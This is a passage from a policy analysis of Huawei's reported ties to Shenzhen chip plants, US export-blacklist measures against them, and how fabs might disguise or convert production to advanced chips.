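Some of the plants' expertise came from Huawei. Tsai and Li report that a former Huawei executive founded Pengxinwei. The select committee also wrote that former Huawei executives run SwaySure, but its sources were two Baidu posts. SwaySure's best-known leaders came from TSMC and Elpida, and both facts are in the headline of an article the committee cited. Si'En's founder, Zhang Rujing, previously co-founded SMIC.

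Former Huawei employees at a chip company are weak evidence that Huawei controls it. Huawei employs about 207,000 people, so a new chip company in its home city would probably hire some of its former staff, whoever owned the company.

Engineers who still work for Huawei are better evidence. In late 2024, Nikkei Asia's *Inside Huawei's mission to boost China's tech prowess* reported that Huawei had hired hundreds of engineers with experience at companies such as TSMC and Intel and was sending them to its production partners. Several industry managers said these teams sit in on the partners' technical meetings and help solve production problems. One team had spent two years with Si'En, which in that time built two more plants and began test production at 14 nm, aiming to reach 7 nm. Si'En's stated products stop at 28 nm, so the Korean claim that it could already make 7 nm chips in 2025 looks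 premature but not absurd. Nikkei Asia's sources also said Huawei's support was instrumental in SwaySure's progress. None of the companies responded to Nikkei Asia's questions.

The teams show that Huawei would know what the plants were making and could move skills quickly from one to another. This matters for estimates of how soon a new plant could produce good chips, because experienced help shortens the learning period. The teams do not prove that Huawei controls the plants, since big electronics customers often send engineers to their suppliers. Huawei sent a similar team to SJ Semiconductor, a packaging company that does not appear on the lists of hidden Huawei plants.

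### SiCarrier and the manufacturing process

SiCarrier, the Guanlan company that makes chipmaking tools rather than chips, has the best-documented ties to Huawei in the group. SZMII says it set SiCarrier up in August 2021, while industry insiders cited by Verdict say the company came out of a Huawei unit that worked on such tools. Both can be true if Huawei provided the people and technology and the city set up and funded the company. TechInsights' *China Analysis* (2025) describes a similar mix of state money and technology inherited from Huawei.

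Huawei transferred about a dozen patents to SiCarrier, according to Chinese patent office records that Bloomberg examined. An unnamed source told Bloomberg that SiCarrier was hiring engineers to work directly on Huawei's projects and telling them not to reveal who they worked for. Huawei replied that an in-depth partnership with SiCarrier on chip technology was "inconsistent with the facts". The patents do not refute that denial, since the examples Bloomberg gives are for soundproofing electronic machines and for data-centre designs. The hiring claim would refute it if true, but it comes from only one source.

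Shenzhen's city fund is still SiCarrier's main investor, according to a Nikkei report relayed by Tom's Hardware. In 2025, Li reported in *Huawei-tied SiCarrier guns for US$2.8 billion funding* that SiCarrier wanted to sell about a quarter of a subsidiary to state and private investors. The sale would give outsiders part of the ordinary tool business but leave the lithography business, the most sensitive part, with the existing owners.

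SiCarrier's presence in a plant does not make the plant Huawei's, as the CXMT case showed. A toolmaker has more influence over a plant if it also installs and tunes the process, especially if the plant is new and has little experience. It is unclear how far this applies to Pengxinwei or Pensun.

### Who buys the chips

The best-documented case of Huawei buying a plant's output is the SMIC-made processor in the Mate60 Pro, which the research firm TechInsights identified in a teardown for Bloomberg. The teardown did not show which building the chip came from. In April 2024, Hmaidi wrote in *Huawei is Quietly Dominating China's Semiconductor Supply Chain* that it was unclear whether the fab belonged to SMIC or to Huawei.

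There is no comparable public evidence for chips from Pengxinwei or Pensun. Such evidence would be useful because a plant that sells everything to one buyer depends on that buyer, whoever owns its shares. SZMII presented Pengxinwei as a contract manufacturer, which should have several customers. That description would be much more believable if other companies showed that their chips were made there.

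### What makes the ties hard to trace

Huawei's ties to the plants are hard to trace in large part because state funds hold the shares. Searching the register for Huawei will not turn up Pengxinwei, because its shareholders are city companies at every level. Ownership can also extend down through further layers. SiCarrier is the largest shareholder in Zetop, which makes optical machines, and it owns Qiyunfang, which released chip-design software in October 2025, according to TrendForce's *Huawei-Related Firms Spur China’s Chip Buildout Across Materials, Photoresist, and EDA* (2025). A researcher can trace Zetop through SiCarrier to the city and still find no Huawei shareholding. Name changes, such as Pengxinxu becoming Pensun, make tracing harder.

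Foreign researchers have also had less information to work with since 2023, when several Chinese data providers restricted overseas access to company records and China broadened its anti-espionage law. Hmaidi, an analyst at MERICS, notes that the law already hampers foreign companies' checks on potential partners. The restrictions make research harder but not impossible. Bloomberg was still using Tianyancha data in December 2023, and SZMII's annual reports are on a Shenzhen government website. Even full access would not settle the main question, because these databases list shareholders and directors but not who attends the technical meetings.

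Hmaidi argues more broadly that the secrecy itself does harm. China assigns leading companies to "national teams" that are supposed to make the country self-sufficient in a technology. Membership brings subsidies and contracts at home but invites foreign sanctions, so the government has become more guarded about the assignments and the companies avoid publicising them. Foreign suppliers therefore cannot tell whom they are selling to, and foreign governments cannot judge how far China has progressed. Hmaidi thinks US policy makes this worse because the Entity List gives companies a reason to hide their achievements.

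The incentive Hmaidi describes is real, but the evidence Hmaidi gives that Huawei is behind the fabs comes largely from the same press reports everyone else uses. Secrecy can also lead outsiders to overestimate Huawei's role, because a claim about eleven fabs can keep circulating even if it is false when nobody can check it. A verification body that relied on such claims might waste inspections on power-chip plants.

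In the RUSI commentary, Umehara sees Huawei's network of companies as deliberately built so that one firm can take over the work of another that falls under sanctions. Umehara treats this as an extension of Huawei's long-standing "spare tyre" policy, which is to keep a backup for anything a foreign government could cut off. The policy reportedly dates from 2003, when an attempt to sell the company to Motorola failed, and it led to Huawei's own chips and operating system. Umehara counts about 160 Huawei-related entities on the US blacklist as of October 2025. In February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, reportedly announced a "Spare Tyre 2.0" involving 2,000 Chinese companies.

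Replacing a blacklisted company with another works better for purchasing than for manufacturing. A new trading company can place a blacklisted company's orders within weeks, but a fab can replace another only if it has suitable tools and a working process. SwaySure's memory lines could not replace Pengxinwei's logic lines. The dates also fit poorly, since SwaySure registered nine months before Pengxinwei was blacklisted. Shenzhen may have wanted spares from the start, but it may just as well have wanted one plant for each kind of chip. Ren's figure of 2,000 companies is also a public boast about Chinese suppliers, and most of those companies may not be hiding anything.

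### The case for an ordinary explanation

Huawei denies the central claims, and told Bloomberg that reports of government support for its chip technology were "entirely speculation and conjecture based on information online". That denial is hard to accept in full. Hmaidi notes that Shanghai's planning commission promised in 2023 to support building a Huawei research centre, which according to Nikkei Asia will work on chip design and chipmaking equipment. But this support does not show that Huawei secretly owns Pengxinwei, and a sceptic can explain nearly all the other evidence without assuming that it does.

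Chinese cities compete to attract chip plants, and SZMII's holdings look like part of that effort. It put 1.4 billion yuan into SMIC's Shenzhen plant, which was to make 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nm and above, and 1.5 billion into a leasing company for the chip industry. It also pledged 3 billion to a national chip fund and backed a power-chip plant with China Resources Microelectronics. On this view, Pengxinwei and SwaySure are two more investments in local industry. Huawei is the obvious customer because it is the city's biggest chip buyer, and it sends engineers because it needs the chips.

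The US blacklist is reason enough for a company to keep quiet abroad about working for Huawei. But Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry, told Kharon, a firm that researches sanctions risks, that affiliation with Huawei is a significant advantage for a Chinese chip company. Inside China, managers may therefore be happy for staff and investors to believe the connection is closer than it is. This is a reason for caution about the claim, made by an insider quoted by Tsai and Li, that everyone in the industry, including factory workers, regards these companies as Huawei's.

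Most of the evidence fits both this account and the idea that Huawei secretly runs the plants. City funding, former Huawei managers, visiting engineers, a change of name and a refusal to answer reporters would be expected either way. The reported instruction to SiCarrier's recruits counts against the ordinary account, because an ordinary supplier has little reason to hide who employs its engineers. So does the reported order to SZMII to support Huawei in particular, though it shows favour rather than control. Both claims depend on unnamed sources. Internal documents showing who approves a plant's budget, senior appointments and production schedule would be far more decisive, but none has become public.

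The evidence that Huawei directs the company is strongest for SiCarrier and reasonable for Pengxinwei. Si'En has a different founder and is backed by a different city, and the evidence supports little more than technical help from Huawei. The American trade group reported that Huawei had acquired Fujian Jinhua, but no published share register confirms this.

Pengxinwei's history is evidence against an intention to deceive a treaty body. When SZMII created the company in 2021, no government was negotiating limits on AI chips. SZMII later published the plant's owner, purpose and capacity target, and it dropped Pengxinwei's name from its annual report only after the United States had blacklisted the company.

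## How the United States has used its export blacklist against the plants

American officials cannot inspect a fab in Shenzhen, but they can make it hard for the fab to buy machines. Their main tool has been the Entity List, the export blacklist that the Commerce Department first used against Huawei in 2019. By the end of 2024 the department had listed six companies from Huawei's reported network, but a year later at least two others were still not on the list.

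### How a company gets onto the list

The End-User Review Committee decides who goes on the list. Commerce chairs it, and the other members are the State, Defense and Energy departments and, where appropriate, the Treasury. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), the main rule aimed at the plants, says the committee needs "reasonable cause to believe, based on specific and articulable facts" that a company has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or that there is a significant risk it will. A company can therefore be listed before it has done anything wrong. The committee can add a company by majority vote but must be unanimous to remove or change an entry. Commerce does not have to consult the public before changing the list.

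Each entry on the list states how Commerce will treat sellers' applications for export licences. Commerce usually refuses applications under a "presumption of denial" but may approve those it reviews "case by case". The seller is responsible for obtaining the licence. The listed company keeps the machines it already has and can still buy anything that US rules do not cover.

The test suits a government that has to act on partial information. It is less helpful to outsiders trying to learn what a plant does, because Commerce publishes its conclusion in a sentence or two, without the evidence behind it.

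### What Footnote 5 adds

An ordinary listing covers American-made tools, but it covers foreign-made tools only if more than 25 percent of their content is American. This leaves a large gap, which includes some tools that American companies make abroad. *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes an etching chamber that Lam Research could not export to China from its US factories. Lam could legally sell the same chamber from its factory in Malaysia to an advanced Chinese fab, even one on the Entity List, provided no Americans helped to make, sell, install or service the chamber.

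In December 2024 Commerce created Footnote 5, a mark on selected blacklist entries, to close this gap. According to the law firm Covington, sellers need a licence to supply a marked company with many kinds of foreign-made chipmaking tools if the tool, the factory that built it or even one chip inside it comes from American technology. There is no minimum share of American content. Nearly every modern tool contains a chip, and nearly every chip has passed through American equipment, so Commerce told sellers to treat even one chip in a tool as a warning sign that the rule applies.

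The exemptions are also broad. They cover 33 allied countries, including the Netherlands and Japan, according to *Protecting the Foundation* (McGuire, 2025). McGuire, a former US official who worked on export controls and is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, gave it as testimony to a House subcommittee. ASML and Tokyo Electron, the largest Dutch and Japanese toolmakers, can therefore ship from home under their own governments' rules, which keep certain advanced tools from advanced Chinese fabs but allow ordinary ones. In practice, Footnote 5 mostly restrains American companies that supply China from factories in third countries. It seems to have had some effect, since McGuire reports that American toolmakers' sales to the restricted fabs slowed in the three months after it came into force.

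### Pengxinwei in 2022, its sister companies in 2024

In 2018, Fujian Jinhua became the first of the plants to go on the blacklist, years before anyone reported that Huawei had acquired it. Jinhua nearly went out of business, according to McGuire, but it had working production lines again by 2025.

Commerce added Pengxinwei to the Entity List on 16 December 2022, with a presumption of denial for all exports to it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additions and Revisions to the Entity List and Conforming Removal* (2022) cited a risk that Pengxinwei would divert goods to "a party on the BIS Entity List", which it did not name. The same document named Huawei as a company to which the memory maker YMTC might divert goods. Sources told DIGITIMES that month that both listings were about Huawei's supply chain. The newspaper described Pengxinwei as a company that procured chipmaking equipment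 and materials. If officials saw it the same way, they may have worried less about the chips Pengxinwei would make than about where its purchases would end up.

The listing covered only Pengxinwei, and the other plants kept buying chipmaking equipment. According to a congressional investigation that McGuire cites, SwaySure, Si'En and Pensun (then called Pengxinxu) were among the top 30 customers of every major American, Dutch and Japanese toolmaker between 2022 and 2024. The toolmakers therefore knew these plants existed, even if the plants hid information about Huawei.

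Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking tools in 2024, more than half of it with American companies. That was 27 percent more than in 2023, which implies spending of about $5.7 billion that year, up from almost nothing in 2022. Spending therefore grew fastest in the first full year after the United States blacklisted Pengxinwei. The totals depend on which companies SemiAnalysis assigns to Huawei, but even half the amount would mean that blacklisting one company had not stopped the network from buying foreign tools.

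On 16 October 2024, the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on the CCP told Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo in a letter that Pengxinxu, SwaySure, Si'En and "potentially many others" were still not on the blacklist. Commerce had listed Pengxinwei because it might pass goods to a blacklisted company, and they argued that sister firms with the same owner and reported ties to Huawei must carry the same risk. They also complained that long negotiations with allies were giving Huawei time to stockpile tools.

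The reported working ties to Huawei are better grounds for suspicion than shared ownership, because SZMII has stakes in much of Shenzhen's chip industry and a different city backs Si'En.

### The rule of 2 December 2024

Seven weeks after the letter, Commerce listed all three companies. Officials must have been preparing a rule of this size for much longer, though the letter may have added pressure. The rule added 140 entities to the list, most of them Chinese toolmakers and their subsidiaries. It also applied Footnote 5 to 16 entries, nine of them new and seven already on the list. The seven included Pengxinwei, Fujian Jinhua, SMIC and three SMIC subsidiaries.

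This time Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security named Huawei, finding that ten of the new entries posed a significant risk of contributing to the company's efforts to support the Chinese government's goal of making advanced chips at home. The ten were three chip plants (Pengxinxu, SwaySure and Si'En), SiCarrier, and six less familiar firms, some of which, judging by their names, make optics, instruments or machinery. Of the ten, only the chip plants received Footnote 5.

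| Company | On the list since | Footnote 5 | How Commerce treats licence applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pengxinwei | December 2022 | Yes, from December 2024 | Presumption of denial |
| Pengxinxu (now Pensun) | December 2024 | Yes | Presumption of denial for a set of sensitive chipmaking tools, case by case for other items |
| SwaySure | December 2024 | Yes | Same as Pengxinxu |
| Si'En | December 2024 | Yes | Presumption of denial |
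| SiCarrier | December 2024 | No | Presumption of denial |
| Pengjin | Not in the 2022 or 2024 rule | No | Not applicable |

Si'En got stricter treatment than Pengxinxu and SwaySure, even though its stated products are among the least advanced in the group. Commerce did not explain the difference. Si'En's reported test production at 14 nm would account for it if officials knew about that production.

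SiCarrier's absence from Footnote 5 is easier to explain, because the footnote is for companies involved in making advanced chips and SiCarrier makes tools. The omission still matters because Chinese toolmakers buy many of their components abroad, and according to McGuire allied countries hardly restrict such sales. A Japanese supplier can therefore sell SiCarrier a vacuum pump or a power generator much as before. McGuire wants Footnote 5 extended to every Chinese toolmaker. If the concern is hidden fabs in the 2030s, restricting SiCarrier may matter more than restricting SwaySure next door, since SiCarrier's tools could one day replace the foreign ones that reveal a fab.

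In the December rule, the clearest official statement linking these companies to Huawei, Commerce said the ten firms might contribute to Huawei's efforts. It did not say that Huawei owned or directed them, and an independent supplier with Huawei as a customer could fit the same description. A Footnote 5 designation is also limited evidence, because the committee gives it to companies that make or develop advanced chips *or risk becoming involved* in doing so. In US export rules, "advanced" starts at 16 or 14 nm for logic chips, about two generations before the processes used for China's main AI accelerators, and it includes some ordinary memory. SwaySure's listing therefore does not prove that it makes parts for AI chips, or that it had made any advanced chip by the end of 2024.

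Pengjin, the power-chip company on the Korean list of Huawei's plants, is not in the December rule. In November 2025 McGuire gave Congress examples of Huawei-affiliated fabs that were still unlisted. One was "Jing Peng Hi-Tech", which is almost certainly Pengjin with its syllables reversed. Another was Dongguan Guangmao, which is probably the company Tsai and Li call DGGMT, one of the few in the network that could plausibly make 7 nm-class chips. Commerce does not appear to have listed Pengjin since, though one name in a long batch would be easy to miss.

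### The Affiliates Rule and its arithmetic

Until September 2025, a listing covered a company and its branches but not its legally separate subsidiaries. A listed firm could set up a new company and buy through it until Commerce noticed and listed that one too. Commerce gave this as its reason for the Affiliates Rule, which it published in the Federal Register as *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025). The rule automatically extends a listing to any foreign company in which listed companies hold 50 percent or more, directly or through other firms. The stakes of different listed owners are added together, and the company is subject to the strictest licence terms that apply to any of them.

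Suppose one listed firm owns 40 percent of a chip plant, another listed firm owns 15 percent, and unlisted investors own the rest:

40 + 15 = 55 percent, which is above the threshold of 50

The rule covers the plant even though neither listed firm owns a majority of it. If the plant then buys half of a trading company, the rule covers the trading company too, because a company covered through its owners counts as listed when the rule is applied to companies it owns. This holds even though the two original firms indirectly own only 27.5 percent of the trading company.

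Now suppose an unlisted city fund owns the whole plant, while Huawei supplies the managers and the engineers and decides what the plant makes:

0 percent in listed hands, which is below the threshold of 50

The Affiliates Rule does not cover this plant. Overlapping boards, large minority stakes and other signs of control raise only a "red flag", which requires the seller to investigate further before shipping. Commerce could still list the plant by name, but that process is slow, and the rule was meant to reduce the need for it.

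Pengxinwei, which SZMII wholly owns, resembles the city-fund case. If Commerce had not listed it by name, the Affiliates Rule would not have covered it. The rule would have more effect on SiCarrier's side of the network. It would cover Qiyunfang, the design-software firm that SiCarrier owns, and it would still cover a subsidiary if SiCarrier sold a quarter of it to outside investors, as SiCarrier planned to do in 2025.

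Commerce could instead list the fund, SZMII. It has listed investors before, including two Chinese investment firms in the December 2024 rule. If it listed SZMII while the Affiliates Rule was in force, the restrictions would cover every company in which SZMII held at least half, whether or not that company had ties to Huawei. Shenzhen could respond by moving its shares in the fabs to another municipal company. To prevent that, Washington would have to list the city's state-assets commission, which would extend the restrictions to a large part of the city's economy.

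The rule was in force for only six weeks, too short a time to learn how well its ownership test worked. Commerce suspended it for one year from 10 November 2025 in a second rule (Federal Register, 2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) then prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027. DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room as BIS extends 50% Affiliates Rule* (2026) links the extension to the US-China truce. Later in the month of the US extension, China extended its suspension of limits on exports of gallium, germanium and other materials to the United States until 27 January 2027, according to *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (王, 2026). Both governments are using their export controls to bargain with each other.

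### Listing companies or restricting tools

Patel and colleagues compare listing companies one by one to whack-a-mole, arguing that China can create new companies faster than Washington can write rules. Their main example is Pengjin, which was free to import nearly all the tools an advanced fab needs while building across the street from blacklisted Pengxinwei. They want the Commerce Department to update the list every month, check maps for unlisted companies beside listed ones, and assume that any tool in China can end up in any Chinese fab.

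Patel and colleagues' argument is more convincing for trading companies than for fabs, which take years to build and equip. News reports named SwaySure and Pengxinxu as suspected Huawei plants in August 2023, and Commerce listed them 16 months later. Patel and colleagues say it took a trivial amount of time to find the neighbouring sites in satellite photographs. A committee that met monthly and acted on press reports could probably have kept up with the fabs, if it accepted some wrongful listings. The events of 2023 and 2024 are mainly evidence that Commerce was slow, and only partly evidence that listing is hopeless.

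McGuire also thinks that entity-based measures cannot keep pace, and proposes restricting tools regardless of the buyer. Commerce would control exports to China of every tool that can process 300 mm (12-inch) wafers. All advanced chips are made on wafers of this size, so the buyer's name, owner and stated purpose would no longer matter. Many older chips are too, including most of those at 90 nm and below, so these controls would also hold back Chinese factories that make chips for cars and washing machines, which McGuire regards as an advantage. A narrower proposal in the same testimony would extend to all of China the limits on tools that Commerce has already identified as chokepoints, including all DUV lithography machines. McGuire would still add more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List to supplement the tool controls.

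Controls on new sales come late because China has already stockpiled chipmaking machines. In 2024 it bought 90 of ASML's immersion DUV machines, 70 percent of ASML's worldwide total, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022. McGuire therefore also wants to stop foreign engineers from servicing the machines. He thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML's help.

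American toolmakers object that restricting only them hands their customers to foreign rivals, and there is good evidence for this. The investigation that McGuire cites found that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's revenue from Chinese companies that American toolmakers could not sell to more than tripled between 2022 and 2024, while their total revenue from China grew by half. Two California members of Congress warned Commerce that some toolmakers risked a "death spiral". Patel and colleagues call this warning absurd, noting that the companies were earning near-record revenue after two years of controls and that Lam recovered within a year from losing what may have been its largest customer.

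Although those results are a good answer to complaints about the controls of 2022 to 2024, they are weak evidence of how a country-wide ban would affect the companies. Patel and colleagues credit Chinese buyers with much of the companies' success, and every major toolmaker was by then earning around 40 percent of its revenue in China. An effective ban would remove most of that revenue.

In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the MATCH Act, which contains a reduced version of McGuire's programme. The House Foreign Affairs Committee took it up the same month, according to The Next Web. The original bill would have banned sales of two kinds of tools to anyone in China, but an amendment narrowed the ban to immersion DUV lithography, according to *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* in Tom's Hardware. Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls. After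 that the United States would apply its own rules to foreign tools containing American technology, according to the office of Senator Pete Ricketts (2026), who sponsored the bill with others.

The bill also names five Chinese companies, including Huawei, and restricts sales to all the facilities they run. Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* presents this as a remedy for front companies. Because the restriction depends on who runs a plant, it could cover a city-owned fab managed by Huawei, which the Affiliates Rule cannot. But applying it to Pengxinwei would require showing that Huawei runs the plant, and no public document does. The lithography ban would not require this evidence because it would apply to every buyer in China.

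The Dutch government rejected the US MATCH Act in November 2026 on grounds of sovereignty and economic risk, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at stake, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026) quotes the Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, calling the bill "extremely unwise" and reports that the EU's trade commissioner also objects. People's Daily is a Chinese state outlet with an interest in quarrels between Western allies, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, reports the same Dutch position. In early December 2026 the bill was still a proposal.

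Both kinds of restriction could also reduce what outsiders know about the plants. Patel and colleagues note that modern tools send technical data back to the manufacturer's support staff, although Chinese security law may limit how much of it is useful abroad. According to McGuire, employees of allied toolmakers still work inside advanced Chinese fabs, including Huawei's, which he considers a loophole. It is a loophole in export controls, but a future verification body might value the engineers' presence because they are among the few foreigners who know what equipment the fabs contain.

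### Companies and sites

The blacklist mainly names companies, and a company is much easier to change than a fab. Pengxinxu can rename itself Pensun, its shares can move from one municipal fund to another, and a new firm can place its orders, while the same machines stay in the same building. Commerce partly accounts for this by including addresses in its entries and updating them. It also lists a few addresses without company names, where it has seen a lot of diversion. But those addresses are often offices that handle paperwork or freight for many firms, and Commerce does not restrict fabs by location alone.

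The more important weakness is that a seller may supply ordinary chipmaking tools to an unlisted Chinese company unless another export rule or a known risk of diversion prevents the sale. Most sales can therefore continue until the US government finds the company, connects it to Huawei and publishes its name. This allowed three suspected plants to become major customers of the world's toolmakers while newspapers were reporting on them.

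A compute agreement could reverse the default by requiring states to declare where their advanced fabs are. Inspectors would then need to know only whether a fab stood at a given address, whether its equipment could make advanced chips, and whether the address had been declared. They could also use the Entity List's low standard of evidence, reasonable cause to believe something is wrong, to justify a visit rather than a penalty.

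Declaring plants by site has its own difficulties, because the parties would have to agree on where each site ends and how to track tools that move between buildings. But the agreement would cover Pengjin's building as soon as it had the tools to make advanced chips, whether Pengjin was owned by Huawei, the city of Shenzhen or a genuine maker of power chips.

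## How a plant can make something other than its stated product

An inspector who knows a plant's address must still find out what it makes, and the company's description may not help much. US export rules have given Chinese chipmakers a reason to call their plants mature, because a mature plant could buy tools that an advanced one could not. SMIC, for instance, announced four large plants for the 28 nm generation, three of them planned for at least 100,000 wafers a month each, according to *China’s Largest Chipmaker Delays New Fab, Sanctions Likely Root Cause* (Tom's Hardware). A plant that can make 28 nm chips may also be able to make finer ones.

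Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis think Chinese chipmakers routinely misdescribe their plants. Their 2024 report is the main source for four often-repeated cases, and the strength of the evidence varies a good deal among them.

### Four reported cases

One case is a pair of SMIC buildings joined by an enclosed bridge, where an automated overhead track can carry wafers between their cleanrooms. One building is on the US blacklist and makes advanced logic chips. The other officially runs only older processes, so SMIC could import tools for it that the blacklisted building could not receive. Patel and colleagues observed the bridge and the difference in legal status. They inferred that SMIC uses the bridge to share restricted tools, and their argument for this is a rhetorical question about whether anyone believes otherwise.

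The inference is reasonable, though large chipmakers elsewhere also link their buildings, simply to balance the load between them. Wafers travel between machines in sealed pods, so a 7 nm wafer could leave the blacklisted building, be etched in the neighboring building and return. The neighboring building would never start or finish an advanced wafer, so its owner could truthfully declare that it ships only 28 nm chips.

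The satellite images of Pengjin's new cleanroom across the street from Pengxinwei are weaker evidence. Patel and colleagues describe Pengjin as a start-up making chips from gallium nitride, a material used in power electronics, and infer that it will share its tools with Pengxinwei. They report no track between the two sites and no machine moved from one to the other. They also point to a new Pensun plant beside SMIC, but chip plants often cluster on industrial estates to share power, water and gas supplies.

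A list of Pengjin's equipment purchases would be good evidence of whether it intends to make its stated product, gallium nitride power chips, but no such list is public. A plant for those chips has little use for immersion lithography machines, so buying them would suggest that Pengjin planned to make something else. SMIC, by contrast, has a legitimate reason to buy them, because a 28 nm plant needs them for its finest layers.

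Patel and colleagues write that a company can have tools delivered to a warehouse and later move them into any fab, restricted or not, but they name no warehouse, machine or date. There is better evidence for the broader practice of buying through intermediaries. In September 2025 the United States blacklisted two Chinese firms for acquiring American chipmaking equipment for SMIC plants, according to Reuters' *US tech clampdown widens to 32 firms across Asia and Middle East* (2025). CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* also cites industry sources who said that SMIC, Huawei and the memory maker YMTC had obtained American tools through shell companies and partner firms. The warehouse method should work better for a cleaning or etching machine than for a lithography machine, which needs specialised maintenance about every six months, often from ASML's own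 engineers.

Deception may have mattered less than it seems. An article in China Leadership Monitor attributes SMIC's ability to make the Mate60 Pro's processor directly to loose American licensing. If Washington approved the sales of the machines, SMIC did not need to hide much. SMIC could also have obtained some machines through licensed sales and others through deception.

The memory maker CXMT changed what it called its manufacturing process without having to move a machine or wafer. The US controls of 2022 restricted tools for making DRAM with a half-pitch (half the distance from one line on the chip to the next) of 18 nm or less. CXMT had called its process 17 nm but then said it was really closer to 18.5 nm, which kept it eligible for advanced tools, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese DRAM maker CXMT 18.5nm node allegedly complies with U.S. export rules*. Patel and colleagues add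 that the US rules of 2023 calculated half-pitch differently, so the process became unrestricted although CXMT made its chips the same way, and the company began calling it 19 nm. They hint that lobbying by an American toolmaker lay behind the new method, but their only evidence is the toolmaker's large sales to CXMT.

Measurements of a later CXMT chip, published on the industry site SemiWiki, show why the method matters. The chip has three main sets of lines, with spacings of 29.8, 41.7 and 47.9 nm. Halving them gives:

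14.9 nm, 20.9 nm and 24.0 nm

Whether the chip is finer or coarser than 18 nm therefore depends on which lines the rule measures. A compute agreement that set limits by generation would have the same problem. The published "feature size" of 16.0 nm matches none of the three, though it is a third of the widest spacing. Commerce eventually stopped relying on the 18 nm threshold. Its January 2025 rule covered all of CXMT's process generations, including one already in mass production, according to TrendForce's *CXMT’s Rapid Expansions Impacted by US Export Controls* (2025).

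### Which tools the generations share

The first three cases all depend on mature and advanced lines sharing machines, and the overlap seems to reach beyond neighbouring generations. SemiAnalysis, as quoted by CSIS, argues that most deposition, etching, measuring and cleaning tools for 7 nm can plausibly also serve a 28 nm line. The US Bureau of Industry and Security partly agrees. Its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) distinguishes machines used only for advanced chips from those that also have legitimate uses in older generations. The shared group includes some immersion lithography machines and various etching, deposition, annealing (brief heating) and cleaning tools.

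The table compares a typical 28 nm line with a 7 nm-class line without EUV. The right-hand column comes mainly from the technical explanations in the rule.

| Type of tool | What a 28 nm line already has | What a 7 nm-class line adds |
|---|---|---|
| Lithography | Immersion DUV for the finest layers, older machines for the rest | More immersion machines per finished wafer, with tighter alignment |
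| Deposition | Machines for most ordinary films | More chambers, including ones for the dense carbon layers used in multiple patterning |
| Etching | Machines for most ordinary layers | More chambers, with closer control over tall, narrow shapes |
| Doping and heating | Standard equipment for flat transistors | Tools that can treat the sides of upright transistors and heat a wafer for milliseconds |
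| Measurement and inspection | Tools suited to larger features | Alignment measurement accurate to better than 0.5 nm, detection of defects of 21 nm or smaller, and 3D measurement of transistors |
| Software and masks | Usually one mask per layer | Software that splits a pattern, and several masks for many of the finest layers |

None of the additions is conclusive on its own. The Bureau of Industry and Security placed most of them in the shared group because older plants may have legitimate uses for them. A few machines are used only in advanced production, including certain tools for insulating very closely spaced wires. A line without a full set of these machines can still make 7 nm chips, perhaps with a lower yield.

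### How repeated patterning makes finer lines

A single exposure with immersion DUV can print lines about 80 nm apart, and a 28 nm chip rarely needs anything finer. *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (Ahmad and Wagner, 2026) examines a cross-section of a Huawei phone processor made on SMIC's newest 7 nm-class process and reports wires only 32.5 nm apart in the lowest layer.

Interleaving separate exposures can close part of that gap, but for its finest layers SMIC appears to use a different form of multiple patterning, in which the first lines determine where the later ones go. The transistors' fins, the thin upright walls of silicon that carry the current, are an example. Ahmad and Wagner infer from the pattern of the fins that SMIC begins with lines 128 nm apart, which one exposure can print easily. The fab coats the lines with an even film and etches the film off the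 flat surfaces, so that it remains only on the two sides of each line. Then the fab removes the original lines. Each has left two thin walls behind, and there are now twice as many lines in the same space. The fab repeats the process, using the walls as the new starting lines:

128 nm → 64 nm → 32 nm

Doing this doubling once is called self-aligned double patterning, and doing it twice is called quadruple patterning. Ahmad and Wagner think SMIC uses quadruple patterning for the fins and the lowest wires, and double patterning for the next two wiring layers, whose lines are 38 and 40 nm apart. The layers from the fifth upward have lines at least 80 nm apart and probably need only one exposure each.

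An ordinary layer needs one exposure and one main etch. Quadruple patterning needs two more film depositions and several more etches, and the fab must then print more patterns to remove unwanted lines. Much of the added work is therefore etching and deposition rather than lithography, which discussions focused on ASML can easily miss.

*The Lithography Loophole*, an April 2026 report from the American Enterprise Institute think tank, says a modern 7 nm logic chip takes more than 80 lithography steps. A DUV fab has to double or quadruple the work on roughly a dozen of the most critical layers. The institute estimates that Chinese plants spend 1.5 to 2 times as many hours per wafer on immersion lithography as TSMC spends on its best EUV machines.

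### Converting a mature line

Suppose a plant makes 40,000 wafers a month at 28 nm, and its immersion machines are just sufficient to expose 12 critical layers once each. That is 480,000 exposures a month. If 7 nm wafers need two immersion exposures for each of 12 critical layers, the same machines can finish:

480,000 ÷ 24 = 20,000 wafers a month

With four exposures per layer, the figure falls to 10,000. Quadruple patterning by the film method needs fewer exposures, but it could easily make etching or deposition the bottleneck instead. A converted plant would probably finish at most half as many wafers as before, not counting any losses from defective chips.

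Buying more tools would recover some of the loss, but the extra chambers need floor space that the building may not have. It would also be expensive, because tools make up 70 to 80 percent of the capital cost of an advanced fab, according to McGuire. Measured by cost, a finished building with the wrong machines is therefore much less than half of what an owner needs.

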